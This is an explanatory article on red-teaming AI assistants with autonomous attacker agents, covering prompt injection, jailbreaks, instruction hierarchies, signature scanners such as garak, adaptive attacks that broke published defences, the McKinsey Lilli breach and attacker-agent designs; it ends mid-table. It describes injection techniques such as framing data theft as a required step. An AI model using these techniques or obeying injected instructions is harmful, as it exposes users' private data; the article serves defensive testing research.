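# Red teaming AI systems with autonomous agents that search for new attacks

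## What an AI system exposes to an attacker

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which describes red teaming as a structured way of probing AI products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. People once did nearly all of this probing by hand, but other AI systems now do a growing part of it. An autonomous red-teaming agent writes an attack, sends it, reads the response, revises the attack and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The attacks it can find depend on what text the target system takes in and what that system can do after reading it.

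### From war games to language models

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) places the origin later, in the US military's Cold War simulations of the 1960s. Computer security took up the idea soon afterwards. According to The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations*, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, a forerunner of the Unix operating system, and his report the following year set out a method for breaking into such systems. Later red teams also used phishing and physical break-ins.

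People first tested language models, the programs behind chatbots, by typing in hostile questions themselves. The AI developer Anthropic released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic's models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they got larger, while the other kinds it tested showed no such trend.

Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write them. The model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions, all generated from a one-line prompt, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it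 for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the training had settled on one kind of question that worked.

Current agents still divide the work this way. The *target* is the system under test, the *attacker agent* is the AI system that plans, writes and revises the attacks, and the *judge* is the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. But the target has changed a good deal since 2022, when a chatbot could only reply with text.

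### The parts of a working assistant

A company might give its employees an assistant that reads their email, searches internal documents and can send messages for them. When an employee asks it to summarise the new mail and answer anything urgent, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), notes saved from earlier sessions and the employee's request into one long text. The model continues this text, and its continuation contains a call to a tool, in this case the mail program. The software runs the call, appends the emails to the text and invokes the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an AI agent by this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

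Text from outside can enter at several points in the loop, and private data can leave at several others.

| Part of the assistant | Who can put text there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The employee, or anyone with the employee's login | The request itself can carry an attack |
| System prompt | The developer | Hidden rules or passwords in it can leak |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit or upload a file that the search covers | A planted file can steer the answer; a confidential one can end up in it |
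| Tool results, such as email | Anyone who knows the address | The body of an email can carry instructions |
| Memory | The assistant, from whatever it read earlier | Hostile text can outlast the session that brought it in |
| Outgoing messages and tool calls | The model | Private data can reach an outsider |
| Surrounding software | The developer and its suppliers | Permissions can be too broad, labels wrong, libraries faulty |

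All these places make up the *attack surface*. An attack's *insertion point* is the one place where it goes, such as the body of a single email.

An attacker can get stolen data out of an AI system by having it send a message, but there are less obvious ways. NIST describes attacks in which the model requests a web address that contains the stolen data, and others that exploit the way a chat window displays images. Memory is a less obvious way for an attacker's instructions to get in. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could be saved in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and take effect later. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and Gemini notified users of changes to its memory.

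The last row of the table gets less testing than it should. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the systems built around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red teaming as a branch of the older practice of network red teaming, partly so that testers also examine the components that contain no AI. This seems clearly right for the company assistant, because an email that takes over the model can do much less damage if the mail tool can only write to colleagues.

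### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

A language model receives all of this material as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares the resulting vulnerability with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately so that it never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent. If a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model receives both as text to continue. David C thinks it very possible that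 nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse.

Developers use role tags to mark whether text came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or another source, and they train models to rank these roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) proposed the ranking that most later work builds on, in which system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over text from third parties. Under this scheme, a model should follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones and ignore or refuse those that conflict. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

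OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, has a longer hierarchy of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the top two levels as mostly prohibitions, which neither developers nor users can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction at one of these levels grants them some. This exception is a problem for the company assistant, because an employee who asks it to answer anything urgent has in effect told it to act on requests in the emails, within limits the employee never specified.

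The ranking is also only a trained tendency, and inside the model the tags are weak evidence of a passage's role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. When they ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening, it classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. That average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked all of it as the user's words.

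So the model gave more weight to a text's style than to its label. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, so the evidence isn't limited to one conversation with one small model. They also tested whether style makes attacks work. Attacks that imitated the target's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% when the same arguments were reworded to remove the imitation. A model can therefore give an email that sounds like the employee some of the employee's authority, even though the software has correctly labelled the email as tool output.

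Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy more reliably, raising its average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The remaining failures still matter against an attacker who can keep trying. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that such training also makes the labels worth attacking, because it gives more influence to any text that the surrounding software has tagged as privileged. If a bug labels a stranger's email as a user message, the model is trained to give the email's instructions the user's authority.

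### Who controls the input and who bears the harm

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions against the intent of its developer or user. It is *direct* when the attacker is the user. For example, an employee might type a message that makes the company's assistant open salary files the system prompt forbids it to open, in which case the company is the victim. Attempts to make the assistant reveal its system prompt are usually direct too.

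In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the assistant. For example, a stranger sends an email, the assistant reads it while preparing an employee's morning summary, and the text leads it to forward the inbox to an outside address. Wallace and colleagues used almost this scenario to introduce the problem in 2024. The employee made a reasonable request and is harmed as a result. NIST distinguishes indirect from direct injection by who attacks and who is harmed. A third party mounts the indirect attack, and in many cases it harms the system's own user.

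A *jailbreak* targets the safety behaviour that developers train into a model. For example, an employee might get the assistant to write a convincing phishing email that it should have refused to write. The user is again the attacker, but the victims are the people who receive the email, and the company may never have written a rule against it. The same trick would probably work on the model alone, without access to a mailbox. Prompt injection, by contrast, exploits the application, and it can do more damage when the application gives the model more data and tools.

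Sources use the term "jailbreak" differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user instruction that tries to override a system instruction to be safe, which makes it one more conflict between instructions of different rank. NIST classes it as an attack by the user but notes that attackers also use jailbreak techniques inside indirect injections. For someone planning a test, the name matters less than who wrote the hostile text and whom it harms, since these determine where the attack has to go and what the judge should look for.

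### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) defines one for a red-teaming agent that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The agent can alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original content at the insertion point, and it can try its attacks on the target a limited number of times.

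For the company assistant, this would let the attacker agent rewrite the body of one email but not the system prompt or the mail program. Its goal might be to get a planted confidential file to an outside address. The judge could then be a short program that checks whether the file was sent. If the goal is vaguer, such as getting a misleading summary, a second language model usually has to read the transcript and decide whether the attack succeeded.

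An attacker's options depend heavily on how much of the system they can see. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. With *white-box* access, the attacker also has the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can calculate which changes to an input will push the output in the desired direction. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. White-box methods matter even to a company whose assistant runs on a closed model, because attack strings computed on an openly available model sometimes work on closed ones.

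Real outsiders often have less than black-box access. The stranger who writes to the employee controls a document that the assistant will read, but may not see any response. The attacker agent in *GPT-Red* sometimes sees everything the target did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities it assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, although it gives the attacker more information than the term usually implies. The weaknesses such an agent finds are real, but a stranger who sees no response might have needed far longer to find them. The stranger does have one freedom the agent lacks, which is to send ten emails instead of altering one.

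The usual summary of a test is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Wallace and colleagues define it as the percentage of test instances in which at least one attack succeeds, and they plot it against the number of queries to the target because it rises as the attacker gets more tries. If each attempt on the assistant succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4%, the ASR would be 4% after one attempt and about 56% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent. The ASR can rise faster than the formula predicts if the agent learns from its failures, and it may stay at zero however often the agent tries in a scenario that the target handles reliably. An ASR of 4% could describe a fairly robust assistant or a weak one, depending on how many emails the attacker could write.

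## How replaying known attacks differs from searching for new ones

A tester who can send the company assistant twenty emails could write them all beforehand, or write each one after seeing how the assistant handled the previous one. Most security scanners send attacks written beforehand. This takes few resources and makes the test repeatable, but a target that passes can still fail against someone who changes the wording.

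### How a signature-based scanner works

A *signature* is a stored pattern by which a scanner recognises a known attack or a known sign of failure. Scanners for ordinary web applications have long relied on them. ZAP's *Active Scan Rules*, part of the documentation of a free web scanner, describes a rule that submits stored attack strings as values in a web address and examines the response. Garak, a free tool from the chip maker NVIDIA, does much the same to language models, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) counts it among the most widely adopted red-teaming frameworks. A typical run of garak has four steps:

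1. The tester names the target, and garak loads its attack modules, which it calls probes. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives their number as more than 190. According to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, each one looks for a single kind of vulnerability, and some send thousands of prompts.
2. Garak sends every prompt to the target and records the output. By default it collects five outputs per prompt, since a model can respond differently each time.
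3. A detector that belongs to the probe checks each output for the failure in question.
4. An evaluator counts the failures, and garak reports a rate for each probe and logs the attacks that worked.

Even for attacks in the library, a clean result is not conclusive. If a prompt makes the target fail one time in ten, five outputs will include at least one failure only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

The scan relies on a stored prompt as the signature of an attack and on the detector's pattern as the signature of a failure. Either signature can cause both misses and false alarms.

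An attack signature misses a weakness when the target resists the stored prompt but would have failed a slightly different one. For example, the developer may have trained the model on that prompt, or a filter may recognise its wording. A weak model can also pass because it lacks the skill the attack requires. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than text-babbage-001, an older model that probably couldn't decode most of them. False alarms come from attacks that don't matter for the target. A translation tool that decodes and repeats a passage is working as intended, even if the library counts this as an injection.

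Filters that guard a model also recognise known attacks, usually with a classifier trained on examples, and their false alarms make the model less useful. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that two such filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that an assistant completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the assistant needed.

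A failure signature is often a word or phrase that a compromised model would produce. Matching on it misses responses that comply in other words, and raises a false alarm when a model quotes the phrase while refusing. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to check the detectors of four scanners. The highest error rate on successful attacks was 37%, for garak's detectors, which relied mainly on string matching. Detectors that used a language model to judge responses were more reliable. Scanners have moved in that direction. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes garak as having both keyword and learned detectors, and Augustus, a similar scanner, combines pattern matching with language-model judges.

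### Mutated templates, fuzzers and models in the loop

NVIDIA describes garak's probes as a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive ones, so the tool as a whole no longer fits the definition of a signature-based scanner. A scan is a replay if the tester could have written down the full list of attacks before contacting the target, however varied the list. The target's responses then play no part in choosing what to send. In a search, each new attack depends on the earlier attacks *a* and the responses *r* to them, so that *a*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

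| Method | What produces the attack | Does the target's response change the next attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompt | A person, before the test | No |
| Mutated template | A program that encodes, translates or paraphrases a stored prompt | No |
| Tailored prompt | A language model that has read a description of the target | No |
| Feedback-guided fuzzing | A program that varies inputs and watches how the software runs | Yes |
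| Multi-turn or tree search | A language model that reads the target's responses | Yes |

Garak's "buffs", modules that encode, paraphrase or translate prompts before it sends them, produce mutated templates. They make the library larger, but they don't use the results of earlier variants to create later ones. Using a language model to write the prompts doesn't by itself make a tool a search either. Giskard, another scanner in Brokman and colleagues' comparison, has a model write new prompts to suit a description of the target, but the model can write them all before the target has responded to any. Microsoft's PyRIT can search, because it can hold a conversation with the target until it reaches a set goal. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated multi-step jailbreak generator that *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) ran as one of its garak probes, is also a search.

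Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer that scrambles inputs at random is replaying a very long list, but many fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and build on the inputs that get furthest. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes one of these, AgentFuzz, which uses a language model to suggest starting inputs. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, including SQL injections. The flaws were in the software around the model, where the program's own behaviour guided the search.

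### The attack as a loop with feedback

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack based on the target's earlier responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) breaks this process into four repeating steps: propose, score, select and update. Against the company assistant, an attacker might propose eight versions of an email and score each by how close the assistant came to sending out the confidential file. The attacker would then select the best versions and use them to write the next eight.

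The score has to reflect partial progress. If the attacker learns only whether the file was sent out, and it never is, all failures look the same and the loop becomes a random search. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it.

They used this loop to attack twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. One method used a model's gradients to edit the attack, another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite promising attacks. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

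Eight of the defences address prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the language model's search, which used up to 800 queries per scenario. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, where the defence, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success |
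|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filters with a classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters with a proprietary detector | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filters with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 |
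| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and flags repeated tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning broke the other four defenses. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective system prompt, and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. It reportedly missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation, but the attacker got past it in every case, while redirecting the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

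Replaying a fixed attack can expose a weak defence. On this model, the static attack success rate (ASR) was 28% with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so no search was needed to see that Spotlighting did very little. Low static ASRs can be misleading, though. On GPT-5 Mini, the template scored 0% with every defence and with none, so it couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the same model with no defence.

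Nasr and colleagues tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. Against the filters, the search used the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending email would not have. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR against MELON was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had its paper and code. The researchers defend these conditions by arguing that a security test should assume the attacker knows the design. I think that is right for judging a defence, but it makes the percentages a poor forecast of how often attacks on a particular company will succeed.

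Human competitors also did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the competitors together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best competitor to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. Although the search kept finding wording that worked, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in its output. Many successful injections, for example, presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user.

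### What later tests found

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with ten defences and a much more limited attacker. The attacker had six rounds per target, learned only how often each attempt succeeded, and had to find text that worked across several different user requests. On GPT-4o-mini, ASR still rose from 0% under the static template to 28% for PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, another filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's ASR rose only to 4.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, with adaptive rates of up to 50%.

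The user's request greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify an action from open-ended ones that leave the action to whatever the assistant reads, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones. An injection can look like ordinary data when the user has asked the assistant to take instructions from data, as in the employee's request to answer anything urgent.

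Defences that restrict what the system can do held up better than those that try to recognise an attack. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and controls where it can go, was the most effective defence in Ma and colleagues' tests, though it reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of five models. Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs because, in most scenarios, the designs would have made their attacks impossible. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when a filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it.

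This is encouraging, but Ma and colleagues' attacker didn't know which defence it faced. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the attacker knows the exact policy and can also try to talk the user into approving an action. According to the paper, the outcome of a strong attack of this kind is still unknown.

Static tests have largely stopped finding successful attacks on the newest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) date this change to mid-2025 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In November 2026, they ran sixteen cooperating attacker agents on each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries to the target. The attacks succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, and in 99% against three open-weight models. The attackers' goals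 were harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, and the Gemini models ran without their external defences. The results therefore show how often a model follows a stranger's instructions, which is a narrower question than whether a deployed product would do damage.

An adaptive test can still be weak. In the same experiments, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost all attacks from weaker Gemini models in the first 150 queries, but attacks from another copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within the same limit. Kurakin and colleagues also tried Siren, which they describe as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on an older Gemini model with its defences on, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 within 25 queries.

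Older algorithms can fail for other reasons. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted TAP and a gradient-based method to assistants that use tools, and Kurakin and colleagues cite it as evidence that gradient-based methods work less well on larger, more recent models. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, ran a published adaptive attack on its own models and found that the attack's reward stayed at exactly zero in most configurations, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper correctly concludes that a failed search of this kind is not evidence of robustness, and claims only that its models resist static attacks.

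### The Lilli case

The best-known claim that an agent found something a scanner had missed concerns Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The fullest account is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026 by CodeWall, a start-up that sells autonomous security testing. On 28 February, CodeWall ran its agent against McKinsey with no login and no human guidance. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), 22 of which required no authentication.

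One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to a database. It accepted JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, but the software pasted the field names into the database command, which left the database open to SQL injection. The agent noticed its own field names in the database's error messages. CodeWall says the agent then made fifteen attempts, using each error to work out more of the command's structure, until the database returned live data, and that it had full read and write access within two hours. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions without sending it a prompt.

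CodeWall adds that ZAP failed to find the flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years, and that the attack cost $20 in tokens.

Some of this is well supported. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) acknowledges a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. CodeWall's post lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files as accessible. The two accounts may be compatible, because data can be accessible without anyone opening it. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, criticises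 the post for blurring this distinction and for offering no screenshots or other proof of the totals.

The case is weaker evidence that agents outperform scanners. The only detailed account comes from a company with a product to sell, and it omits the exact inputs and ZAP's settings. ZAP's *Options Active Scan Input Vectors screen* lists JSON among the formats that the scanner attacks, but by default it attacks only the values, as Simon Bennetts of the ZAP project explained in a December 2025 forum thread, *How to Perform all XSS Attacks on POST Body*. He wrote that a script can make ZAP test the names as well, but that this would typically double the scan time and usually isn't effective. A default scan would therefore have skipped the vulnerable spot. A fair comparison would enable the script and supply the 22 endpoints, but nobody has published such a run.

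The bug was also an old one. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that the entry route was ordinary web insecurity and that the AI only made the consequences worse. D'Angelo's company makes a red-teaming tool, but the published facts support this reading. If CodeWall's account is accurate, the agent tried a known technique at an unusual insertion point because an error message gave it a reason to. Whoever configures a scanner has to decide in advance whether attacking field names is worth doubling the time of every scan, while an agent can attack them only where something looks promising. That seems to me a real advantage, although one case with undisclosed settings can't show how large it is.

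It is also debatable whether this was red teaming, which requires the owner's permission. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation. But according to the independent commentary, such a policy isn't blanket permission to explore a production database, and nobody has confirmed that Lilli was within its scope.

### What scanners do better

Scanners keep several advantages, the most obvious being that they cost less because they don't need a capable model as the attacker. They don't necessarily send fewer queries to the target, since a single garak probe can send thousands of prompts and Kurakin and colleagues' swarm stopped at 320 per scenario. A company can afford to replay a library every time a developer edits the assistant's system prompt, but few would pay to run a swarm of frontier models each time.

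Repetition also makes results comparable. If last week's version of the assistant resisted a stored attack and this week's repeatedly fails to, the change in the assistant is the likely cause. With an adaptive attacker, the cause might be a luckier search. *Weakest Link in the Chain* used garak to compare reasoning models with other models on the same 35 probes. Adaptive attacks are much harder to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues note that almost none of the published attackers can be rerun when a new model comes out, because most of their developers withhold the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse.

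Stored checks also work well for known flaws in ordinary components. ZAP has a rule that tests whether a misconfigured server exposes the private metadata of a cloud machine. The right request is already known, so searching for it again would waste money. Language models can be poor substitutes for this sort of tool. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested how well three locally run open models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, found vulnerabilities in source code. They took 30 to 90 seconds per file and raised many false alarms, including one that reported a standard constant for the day Monday as a hard-coded secret. However, these models are far behind the current frontier.

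Stored attacks sometimes succeed more often than new ones. Brokman and colleagues found in 2024 that scanners built around static attacks had higher success rates than those whose attacks a language model wrote, though those rates came from the scanners' own unreliable detectors. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the static template occasionally did better than the adaptive attack, mostly against weak defences. This was partly an artefact of the test design, which required the adaptive attack to differ from every text it had started from, even when one of those texts already worked. A tester without that rule would replay the known attacks first and search only where they fail. Any attack the search finds can then be added to the library of known attacks. Ma and colleagues released their optimised injections for others to replay.

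## How an autonomous red-teaming agent searches

Attacker agents differ in how much of the search they do themselves. One might only reword an email that a tester has already planned, while another might decide to attack the company assistant through a shared document. Developers call both kinds autonomous, but the two can find different weaknesses and cost very different amounts to build.

### What the agent decides for itself

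An attack on the company assistant involves five decisions. Four are the wording of the hostile text, the *technique* (a way of building the attack, such as presenting the theft of a file as a step the assistant must finish first), the insertion point and the goal. The fifth is how to write the *attack program*, the code that generates attacks, sends them and chooses what to try next. The more of these decisions an agent takes over from people, the more autonomous it is.

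The least autonomous agents mainly choose the wording of an attack. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls et al., 2026) studies a loop of this kind, in which a benchmark supplies the goal and the insertion point while a language model writes and rewrites the attack. The agent in *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) also picks techniques, but only from seven ready-made tools.

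Other agents build up a collection of attack techniques. PIMiner, presented in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), develops them by trial and error. AutoRedTeamer reads research papers and programs the attacks it finds there. According to *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the agent can also start with only a risk category, such as hate speech, and write the specific harmful requests itself, so it partly chooses its own goal.

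Two systems go further and write the attack program. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the file that generates all the attacks. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs complete red-teaming systems.

| System | What the agent decides | What people or a benchmark decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' loop | Wording | Goal, insertion point, attack program |
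| RedEvoAgent | Which stored technique to use next | Techniques, harmful requests, attack program |
| PIMiner | Wording, technique | Goal, insertion point, attack program |
| GPT-Red | Wording, technique | Usually the goal and insertion point |
| AutoRedTeamer | Wording, technique, sometimes the specific request | Risk categories, attack program |
| AutoRISE | Wording, technique, attack program | Harm categories, targets, scoring |
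| AgenticRed | Wording, technique, attack program | Harmful requests, targets, scoring |

GPT-Red's place in the table shows that an agent's autonomy is distinct from its strength. OpenAI used more compute on GPT-Red than on any previously documented safety training run, yet GPT-Red makes fewer of the five decisions than AutoRISE, whose two main runs cost a total of $116.

None of these agents can freely choose where to insert its attack. CodeWall's agent could, if CodeWall's account is accurate, since it singled out the JSON field names without help. In attacks on the company assistant, this freedom could matter more than how well the agent writes, because an agent that may edit only the bodies of emails will never discover that a shared document works better.

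### Search with a fixed model

In the simplest kind of search, the attacker's weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by reading about its earlier attempts. Kang and colleagues describe one round in four steps. The proposer supplies an attack *x*ₖ for a task *q*. Running it produces a trajectory *τ*ₖ, the record of the target's replies and tool calls and of their effects. A judge *J* then returns 1 for success or 0 for failure:

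*τ*ₖ = Exec(*q*, *x*ₖ),  *y*ₖ = *J*(*q*, *τ*ₖ)

After a failure, a critic *C* works out what went wrong, and the proposer *P* uses this criticism to write the next attack:

*c*ₖ = *C*(*τ*ₖ),  *x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ, *c*ₖ)

If the assistant summarises a hostile email but doesn't send out the confidential file, the critic might conclude that the assistant rejected the instruction as unrelated to the employee's request. The proposer would then try to make sending the file look like part of that request.

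The critic and proposer can share a session with the target or run separately, and Kang and colleagues tested which arrangement works best. They used the same underlying model for every role, so only the division of work changed. The targets ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 in simulated telecom, office, customer-management and coding environments. The judge checked the final state of the environment, so an attack counted only if the harmful action had happened.

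Attacks succeeded in 57.3% of tasks when separate sessions acted as critic and proposer. The rate rose to 63.2% when the target's own session explained each failure and a separate session wrote the next attack. It fell to 46.2% when the target's session did both.

The target's session makes a good critic because it still contains the instructions, tool results and reasoning that led to the failure. Removing the reasoning lowered success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the session is a poor proposer, partly because the target often refuses to help attack itself. Refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks when it had to write the next attack.

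Refusals can't be the whole explanation, though. In one GPT-5.1 setup, the target refused in only 3.6% of tasks, but the success rate of direct attacks dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model produced weaker attacks without refusing, but they don't claim it did so on purpose.

A company testing its own assistant can ask it why it ignored a test email, which an outside attacker can't do. This helps the company find weaknesses before attackers do, but it makes the test's success rate an even worse forecast of what those attackers would achieve.

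Search methods also differ in how many lines of attack they follow at once. PAIR keeps revising a single prompt. TAP explores several branches and drops the unpromising ones, which makes a bad first idea less damaging but uses many more queries.

### Memory and strategy libraries

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one scenario to the next. If an agent needs eight emails to learn that the assistant trusts anything resembling a calendar reminder, it will have to learn this again for the next employee's request. Keeping a memory of earlier attacks avoids this repetition.

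AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, keeps a library of attacks stored as code. One of its two agents expands this library. It searches an academic database for papers on jailbreaks from the past year and scores them on novelty and reported performance. It then writes the promising attacks as Python classes and combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. Each attack is tested on part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the agent reworks any that succeeds less than 30% of the time. The library started with four attacks developed by people, and the agent added eight.

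The other agent runs the tests. It takes a harmful request and chooses attacks from the library, often applying several in sequence. Its memory records which attacks it used on past requests, each attack's success rate and cost, and which attacks it has already tried on the current request. When a new request resembles an old one, the agent can begin with the attacks that worked on the old one.

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with other methods on 240 HarmBench requests, including AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of written strategies by experiment, and the Pliny prompt, a fixed jailbreak written by a human expert.

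| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per request (Llama) | Model calls beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 26 | – |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 762 | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| Pliny prompt | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | – | – |
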